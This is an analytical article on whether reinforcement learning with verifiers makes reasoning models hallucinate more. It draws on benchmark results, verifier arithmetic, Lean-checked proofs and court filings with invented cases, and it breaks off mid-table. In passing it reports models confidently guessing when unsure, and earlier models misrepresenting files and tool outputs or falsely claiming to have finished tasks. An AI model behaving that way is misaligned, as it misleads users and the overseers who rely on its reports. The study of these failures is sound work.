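Models trained with RLVR seem to have learned a habit of always finishing with an answer, from problems that always had one, rather than lost the ability to recognize a flawed question. Restoring a lost ability should take a lot of teaching, but a two-sentence prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score from 47% to 75%, and ten updates on one problem raised it to 86% while detection stayed the same. In Shi and colleagues' study, the larger models also recovered when the reward for abstaining covered only a tenth of the training problems.

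These experiments don't fully establish that RLVR leaves detection intact, because they measured different stages of training. Li and Gu ran their probe before and after the abstention training, on models that had already learned to reason. Someone would have to run the same probe before and after RLVR. Yin and colleagues came closest, and their results leave room for some real damage. They compared the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO on GSM8K, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The score stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but dropped below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. This drop could mean that the model lost information about missing tools, or only that it now stores the information differently. A probe would help distinguish between these two explanations.

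The habit explanation also applies best to questions whose flaw is visible in the text, such as the payphone problem, which lacks a rate. A question about an obscure fact has no such flaw, so the model may have no diagnosis to override. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method wouldn't help with factual errors where neither the model's activations nor the prompted teacher shows any sign of doubt.

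## Do released reasoning models make up more facts than earlier models?

Some 2025 reasoning models made up more facts than earlier models. OpenAI's o3 gave about twice as many false answers about people as its predecessor, o1. As of late 2026, reasoning models show no single trend. They have both the lowest hallucination rates measured on hard factual questions and some of the highest. The differences seem to come mainly from how many facts a model has learned and how readily it declines to answer. Developers change both between releases, along with much else, so comparing released models is weak evidence about the verifier's effect.

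### The o3 and o4-mini results

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a report on the models' safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). The card included results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions that draws on public facts about people.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
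| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The PersonQA result started the debate because o3 was more accurate than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. Both can happen if o1 declined many questions that o3 answered. OpenAI defined the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, but accuracy and hallucination rate are probably both shares of all questions, because they never add up to more than 1. o4-mini's SimpleQA figures are also close to the 24% right and 75% wrong that OpenAI later published for it.

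If so, the remainder is the share of questions that each model declined. On PersonQA that is 37% for o1 and 8% for o3. So per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. (These are net changes, since o3 may also have changed some answers to questions that both models attempted.) o1 got 75% of its attempted questions right, and o3 got 64%. The extra answers are worth having only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 12/17, or about 0.7, of the benefit from a right one. On SimpleQA, o1 declined 9% of questions and o3 declined almost none, and o3 gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

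OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its small size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Its explanation for o3 was that the model "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. OpenAI did not say why o3 does this, and acknowledged that more research was needed to find the cause.

A binary reward encourages guessing, which would produce this pattern. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so comparing it with o3 doesn't isolate the effect of that training. OpenAI might also have made o3 more forthcoming in some other way. The pattern wasn't permanent, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, declined 52% of SimpleQA questions.

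### Three ways to train a reasoning model

DeepSeek had reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA than its non-reasoning counterpart, which seemed to contradict OpenAI's experience. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, suggested that the training recipe explains the difference. They sorted released reasoning models into three groups:

- models that first imitated written reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) and then had reinforcement learning with a verifier;
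- models that had only the reinforcement learning;
- models that had only the imitation, usually of a stronger model's reasoning.

They compared each model with a non-reasoning relative on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, without giving the models any reference text. The table shows the accuracy of the non-reasoning relative (before) and the reasoning model (after).

| Training | Non-reasoning model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
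|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
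| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

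All four models trained with the full recipe gained accuracy on both sets. The RL-only models lost accuracy in five of six comparisons, and every distilled model had a lower average accuracy over the two sets.

The comparisons behind this neat pattern are uncontrolled. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested released models without training any themselves, so the data, the number of training steps and the settings all vary. The baselines vary too. In the first group, three of the four are finished chat models or a chat mode, while in the other groups nearly all are base models that saw three worked examples in the prompt. The Qwen3-32B row compares two modes of the same weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of training.

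The choice of baseline can reverse the result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 7.4% on SimpleQA here and 7.3% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. It seems to have lost knowledge compared with the base model, which scored 9.7%, but to have gained some compared with the instruct model, which declined many more questions and scored 5.3% in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up, because a response that declines to answer or never finishes is marked wrong just like an invented answer. In an example from Yao and colleagues, DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said, and it repeated a false quotation until it ran out of room, without ever giving an answer. They had another model check wrong responses for repetition of a flawed idea and for final answers that didn't match the reasoning. On TriviaQA, it found the first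 fault in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses and the second in 4.3%, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so these faults could account for at most about 12 points of its 20-point loss.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation for DeepMath-Zero's loss of accuracy. On average, training changed the weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B nearly 300 times as much as those of DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy. A small change can still do damage, but DeepMath-Zero seems more likely to have kept most of its trivia and become worse at producing it.

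### What happened to calibration

Yao and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA, using agreement across ten sampled answers as the model's confidence. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which roughly estimates average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (imitation, then RL) | 68.1% → 70.8% | 0.146 → 0.120 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
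| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | 54.5% → 34.4% | 0.114 → 0.156 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B (imitation only) | 60.6% → 62.3% | 0.110 → 0.183 | 0.72 → 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (imitation only) | 64.3% → 58.6% | 0.112 → 0.127 | 0.76 → 0.71 |

They conclude that the full recipe improves calibration and that either half alone harms it. The last column suggests a different reading. GLM-4-Z1-32B's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy rose. DeepMath-Zero apparently became less consistent in its answers, but its accuracy fell even faster, so its ECE rose. Only Qwen3-14B seems to have become more confident without becoming much more accurate, and it had no reinforcement learning of its own. The sums are approximate because accuracy was measured on single answers and ECE on the most common of ten.

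Yao and colleagues also claim that the RL-only and distilled models lost internal information about their own uncertainty. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations, before it starts to answer, whether its answer will be right. But nine of the ten figures in the table of probe results match the TriviaQA accuracies, including DeepMath-Zero's 54.5% before and 34.4% after. Only the baseline for MiMo differs. This is presumably a copying error, so the published numbers can't support the claim.

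### Twelve models and three proposed causes

Li and Ng (2025) blame reinforcement learning more directly in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions; HalluQA, a similar Chinese set; and HaluEval, which asks the model which of two given answers is correct. However, only two of the six reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled from R1.

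Li and Ng's fuller results include a pair of OpenAI models that shows the opposite pattern. Each cell gives the share of truthful or correct responses, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

| Pair | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 53.0%, 45.2% | 70.6%, 51.8% | 59.1%, 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0%, 62.4% | 62.6%, 70.2% | 53.1%, 56.0% |
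| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7%, 6.9% | 38.4%, 11.6% | 32.0%, 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4%, 8.8% | 36.7%, 14.6% | 12.2%, 4.6% |

The HaluEval scores are suspicious because a model that didn't know the facts and chose between the two answers at random would score about 50%, not 11.6%. Either the models systematically preferred the false answers, or many responses contained no usable verdict. The second explanation is plausible for the small distilled models, which often ran out of tokens in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The drop from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 is harder to dismiss, because Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval responses in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

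They propose three theoretical causes, all based on a binary reward.

The first is noisy learning. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, they show that the variance of the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p). That product peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is only about 0.02 when p is 0.02, although they describe the variance as extremely high when p is small. The variance divided by the square of the average signal, (1 − p)/p, does grow as p shrinks, from 1 when p is one half to 49 when p is 0.02. So learning from rare successes is erratic, but that doesn't by itself make a model invent facts.

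The second is randomness. To find a rare right answer, the policy has to keep trying many responses, and Li and Ng argue that this variety increases the risk of hallucination. Their proof assumes that the policy keeps exploring but doesn't show that training causes this, and Ma and colleagues found that confidence rose and its variance shrank during GRPO. More randomness would also tend to produce errors that vary between attempts, rather than confident ones.

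The third result is that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets stuck, because it never receives a reward and so gets no signal to change. This is an extreme case of the result that problems a model never solves have no effect on training. It explains how an existing confident error can survive training, but not how training could create one. None of the three results predicts that a model will answer more factual questions wrongly after training on mathematics.

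### Rewarding true steps

Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), checks the reasoning as well as the final answer:

1. It splits the reasoning into sentences, and a separate model compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise.
2. The average of these scores is added to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer, and GRPO calculates an advantage for the whole response.
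3. The method reverses the advantage for sentences that don't deserve it. If a response has an advantage of +1.73, a false sentence in it gets −1.73. If a response has an advantage of −0.58, a true sentence in it gets +0.58.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with this method on about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its score on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0% and on HalluQA from 39.5% to 52.0%. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data did worse on both HaluEval and MATH-500, and so did a version that added the factuality scores without reversing any advantages. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from the model learning to give a clear verdict, since its starting score was slightly below chance. The method needs a reference passage for each factual question, which restricts the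 training data.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, reports that reasoning models hallucinate substantially more than their non-reasoning counterparts when they write long answers. Reinforcement learning with only an automatic factuality score as the reward led the model to write less detailed or less relevant answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward that combined factual precision, detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks and made the answers 23% more detailed.

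### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The most up-to-date comparison of frontier models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model has to answer from memory, and it may decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines the main error measure as

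hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. On PersonQA, the same formula would give about 30% for o1 and 80% for o3, a larger gap than OpenAI reported. Besides this rate, the benchmark has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Each error loses one point, so the score favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident.

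The two measures can favor different behavior even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 95% on 60 questions, 60% on 20 and 10% on the last 20. If it answers the first 80, it gets 69 right and 11 wrong, for a net score of 58 and a hallucination rate of 35%. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Its net score falls to 54, but its hallucination rate drops to 7%. The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases, but it applies a stricter confidence threshold for answering in the second.

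### Frontier models in late 2026

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported positive scores for four of 40 models. As of December 2026, the leader is Claude Fable 5.2, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. This implies that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly, giving more than six right answers for each wrong one. But its hallucination rate works out to about 57%, because it still usually answers when it doesn't know.

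Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Carbon does get at least 45% right, it answers at most about 2% of all questions incorrectly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows a lot.

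Between these releases, Anthropic repeated the o3 pattern on a smaller scale. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from its figures for accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | about 22.0% | 63.6% | about 43 |
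| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | about 23.8% | 72.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.1's right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so its net score didn't change. Its hallucination rate rose by 9 points, partly because the rate is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and there were fewer of those. Wrong answers fell by about half from Fable 5.1 to 5.2. The true improvement may be larger, because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that most models had come to answer correctly, which lowered most scores.

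Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models confirms the first of these changes. It covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

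Another kind of hallucination became less common. In about 4,100 automated test investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier Claude models to misrepresent the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. It also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. Users may therefore see fewer made-up claims than before when they ask about a document, but more when they ask for an obscure fact.

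Anthropic's other 2026 releases also show no consistent trend. In June, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a 50% hallucination rate for Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience and attributed it to the model answering more often when uncertain.

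These figures are for hard questions, and SimpleQA's were selected because GPT-4 had trouble with them, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to anonymized ChatGPT queries contained errors 30% less often than those of GPT-5.1 Thinking, which is also a reasoning model.

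### What else changed between models

Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning have very different hallucination rates, which suggests that this training alone doesn't set the rate. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis's figures from June, lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Companies don't disclose how much RLVR each model had, so the models with the highest rates could have had the most. But the lower rates show that a model can learn to reason and still decline to answer when it doesn't know.

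How much the models know has also changed. In April 2026 the highest accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis was 57%, for GPT-5.5, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2 in December. A model that knows more makes fewer errors overall, even if it guesses just as often. How much a model knows depends on its size, its training data and the data's cutoff date, none of which depends on a verifier.

Developers also choose how cautious a model should be, and their choices seem to differ. In the November 2025 results, Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because their models were accurate. Anthropic's approach looked different by June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Such shifts could come from the reward, from training examples of declining to answer, or from instructions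 about when to answer.

Some of the measured differences come from the product around the model. Fable 5 passes requests that trigger its safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so Fable 5's score is partly that of the older model. The blog post's rate for Fable 5 was 48%, well below the 63.6% that Artificial Analysis gave in September, so the settings or scoring method may also matter a good deal.

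In the current results, the amount of reasoning is the only factor that varies while the weights stay fixed. Fable 5.2 got 77% right at its high effort setting, 78% at the next and 79% at the maximum. Its net scores were 64, 65 and 67, which implies that wrong answers stayed at 12% to 13%. In this model, at least, more reasoning at the time of answering slightly increased the share of right answers without increasing the share of invented ones.

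## Which errors reach users when no verifier stands in the way?

Most of the errors that reach users come from hard questions, and they look like ordinary answers. Without a verifier, users get all of the model's wrong answers, most of which a verifier would have replaced with "no answer". The model is no worse than it was in training, where the verifier scored its answers but never corrected them. Errors have also got into mathematics papers and court filings when nobody applied an available check. In one set of experiments, people who saw wrong AI advice seldom chose to say "I don't know".

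### A thousand questions

Suppose users ask a model 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and it answers 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly. If users get one unchecked answer to each question, 40 of the easy answers and 160 of the hard ones are wrong. The overall error rate is 20%, but the hard questions, a fifth of the total, produce four-fifths of the errors.

Suppose a perfect verifier checks each answer before users see it, and the model can make up to four independent attempts at each question. A hard question goes unanswered only if all four attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so about 82 of the 200 hard questions get no answer. For an easy question the probability is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. Users get about 918 right answers, no wrong ones, and 82 admissions of failure.

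Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model has only one attempt.

| Questions | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 722 | 4 | 74 | 0.6% |
| 200 hard | 38 | 16 | 146 | 30% |
| All 1,000 | 760 | 20 | 220 | 2.6% |

The error rate is 2.6%, but it rises to 30% for someone who consults the model only on hard questions. The verifier keeps 180 wrong answers from reaching users, but it also discards 40 right ones. Using it is better than having no verifier if a wrong answer does more than 0.22 times as much harm as a right one does good.

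The verifier also changes what a failure looks like. When a verifier checks the answers, a failure is either a rejection, so the user knows to look elsewhere, or one of the 20 errors that the verifier couldn't detect. Without it, all 200 failures are answers in the same format as the 800 right ones, and often in the same tone. The small RLVR models that Damani and colleagues tested stated nearly 100% confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A model could mark its own failures by declining to answer, but training with a binary reward discourages this.

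Training can therefore make a model more accurate and still increase the number of errors that users see. For example, an earlier version of this model might be able to answer 90% of 800 easy questions and 15% of 200 hard ones correctly, and say "I don't know" to half of the rest. It would give 750 right answers and 125 wrong ones, and decline 125 times. If RLVR raises its accuracy to 95% and 20% and stops it declining, users get 50 more right answers and 75 more wrong ones. These rates are invented, but OpenAI's o3 differed from o1 in the same way on questions about people. If a model hardly ever declined before training, higher accuracy means fewer errors.

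### The error rate among accepted answers

The same calculation works for any verifier. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

error rate among accepted answers = (1 − p)b ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and pass, and the denominator is the share of all answers that pass. For the hard questions, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.27, or about 30%.

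The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

accepted wrong answers ÷ accepted right answers = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [b ÷ a]

The factor b/a depends only on the verifier. Here it is 0.105, so checking divides the odds of an error (wrong answers per right answer) by 9.5 at any level of difficulty. On easy questions the odds fall from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 180, and on hard questions they fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 5. If the model is right less than 9.5% of the time, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. On a question with no valid answer, p is zero, so any answer the verifier accepts is an error.

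The example assumes that b is the same for easy and hard questions. Wrong answers to hard questions may well be harder to detect, which would raise the error rate on those questions above 30%.

The formula also shows why a verifier's published precision may not hold elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi report that at most 1% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are wrong. If half of the answers in the tests behind that figure were right, b/a would be about 0.01. On problems that a model solves only 5% of the time, the same checker would then pass about one wrong answer for every five right ones.

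### More attempts, more undetected errors

Letting the model try again after each rejection recovers many of the missing answers, but also lets more errors through. The table shows the outcomes for the 1,000 questions over four independent attempts with the imperfect verifier.

| Attempt | Questions still open | Right answers added | Wrong answers added | Wrong share of those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
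| 1 | 1,000 | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 220 | 95 | 12 | 11% |
| 3 | 113 | 26 | 9 | 24% |
| 4 | 78 | 15 | 6 | 29% |

After four attempts, users have 896 right answers and 47 wrong ones, and 57 questions remain unanswered. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an answer, and 64 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

The share of wrong answers rises with repeated attempts because the easy questions drop out early and leave the hard ones. An accepted answer to a hard question has the same 30% chance of being wrong on every attempt. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making because it adds nearly eight right answers for each wrong one. A third attempt adds only about three, so it does more harm than good.

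The assumption that attempts are independent is too optimistic. If DeepSeek's R1 had its average 79.8% chance of solving each AIME 2024 problem on every attempt, 64 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all. Instead, R1 solved only 90.0% of the problems and failed the rest on all 64 attempts.

Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 200 hard questions and never solves the other 160. One unchecked answer per question gives the same 160 errors as before. But if the model gets four attempts per question with a perfect verifier, 160 questions now go unanswered instead of 82, because trying again doesn't help.

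With the imperfect verifier, the result depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, the verifier has four chances to accept an error on each unsolvable question. It accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%, which gives about 55 wrong answers alongside 40 right ones. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time and the verifier always judges that answer the same way, only 16 wrong answers get through, however many attempts the model makes.

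### Unit tests as an imperfect verifier

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured these effects on coding tasks. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the ceiling it describes applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

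They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests acted as the verifier, and longer test suites determined which of the accepted programs were correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more of its accepted programs failed the longer tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families.

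Some of the weaker models couldn't match a single unchecked GPT-4o answer even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first tries. Similarly, unlimited attempts bring the model in the 1,000-question example to 93.6% right, so a stronger model that is right 95% of the time without a verifier would beat it.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. If the tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones, about 1% of the accepted programs are incorrect for a model with 90% accuracy, and about 19% for a model with 30% accuracy.

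Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when errors are penalized. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, and a task with no accepted program scored zero. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even ignoring the cost of computing. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The share of errors rose with more attempts because most tasks were either very easy or very hard for each model. The researchers couldn't explain why the rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama models.

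Among ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests, one was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another failed on an empty list, and another was too slow on large inputs. A programmer trying out the code on a few ordinary cases could easily miss all three errors.

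Some programs that fail the longer tests are not wrong. In Gupta and Joshi's MBPP figures, only about half of them were, and Stroebl and colleagues note that many of the tasks are ambiguous about unusual inputs. The true error rates are therefore probably lower than the paper suggests but still above zero, so a ceiling remains.

The experiment was also easier than real use because people had written the tests in advance. If a model has to write the tests, they may reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones.

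### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Even a very reliable check helps only with the work it covers. Around 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came with some code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. A formal proof that relied on the same error should have failed to compile.

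This is very weak evidence that the formal proofs kept errors out. All three papers failed because of the same error, so they count as a single event. Even if Lean made no difference, an error in a randomly chosen paper would have a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 proofs needed repairs within the first few days, which it describes as normal for research at this level.

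Readers of OpenAI's results had two advantages over someone with a single chatbot answer. First, they could see which results had Lean code and read the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Second, they saw few of the model's failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published papers on 372, so roughly nine in ten had no public answer. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

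A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

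A smaller version of this gap occurs in OpenAI's repository. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to think the remaining checks will fail. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume Lean has checked the main theorem.

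Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code. Anthropic had to provide temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Some formal statements are hard to read. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

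None of this shows that RLVR caused the sign error. Mathematicians make sign errors too, and nobody has published a comparison with a version of the model trained without RLVR.

### Court filings with invented cases

A basic check is much simpler for legal citations, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the cited decision. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, describes a petition to the Utah Court of Appeals that cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that existed only in ChatGPT's output. An unlicensed law clerk had used ChatGPT, and neither of the lawyers reviewed the petition before filing it. Opposing counsel found the problem, and the database records a $1,000 penalty.

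In the Avianca case, an injury claim against the airline, lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Charlotin recounts that they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, so the lawyers were in effect using the model that had made the error to verify it.

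The number of known cases about tripled in less than ten months. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a guide for risk managers by the vendor Vaquill.

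The count can't be turned into an error rate. In a description that beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, Charlotin says the database covers court decisions, not every fake citation or every use of AI in a filing. It misses invented cases that nobody caught and filings whose authors checked them in time. The increase could come from more lawyers using AI, from more careless use, or from judges and opponents looking harder, so it is weak evidence of whether the models have become more or less reliable.

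A lookup would also miss some errors. Some of the other cases cited in the Utah petition were irrelevant to the argument, and someone would have to read the decisions to find that out, because a search for the case names wouldn't reveal it. In the formula, a lookup's b is near zero for invented cases but much higher for real cases that don't support the claim.

Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind. It also mentions a new US court rule that makes the lawyer the verifier by requiring filers to check that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

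These cases don't show that RLVR was the cause. The Avianca filing dates from 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so ChatGPT could already invent convincing cases without that kind of training. A list of court decisions also can't show whether models trained with a verifier invent more or fewer cases than others. To find that out, someone would have to give the same legal questions to models from before and after RLVR and look up every citation.

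### Do people notice?

Without an automatic verifier, the reader is the last check. A reader who knows the subject, or who finds an answer suspicious, can reject it or look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with a total of 3,132 participants, that tested how well this check works on questions chosen because the AI would answer them wrongly.

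The questions were about small visual details in films. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, gives examples such as the color of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Few people remember such details, so "I don't know" is often the sensible answer.

The effect was large. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, gives these averages:

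| | Without AI | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
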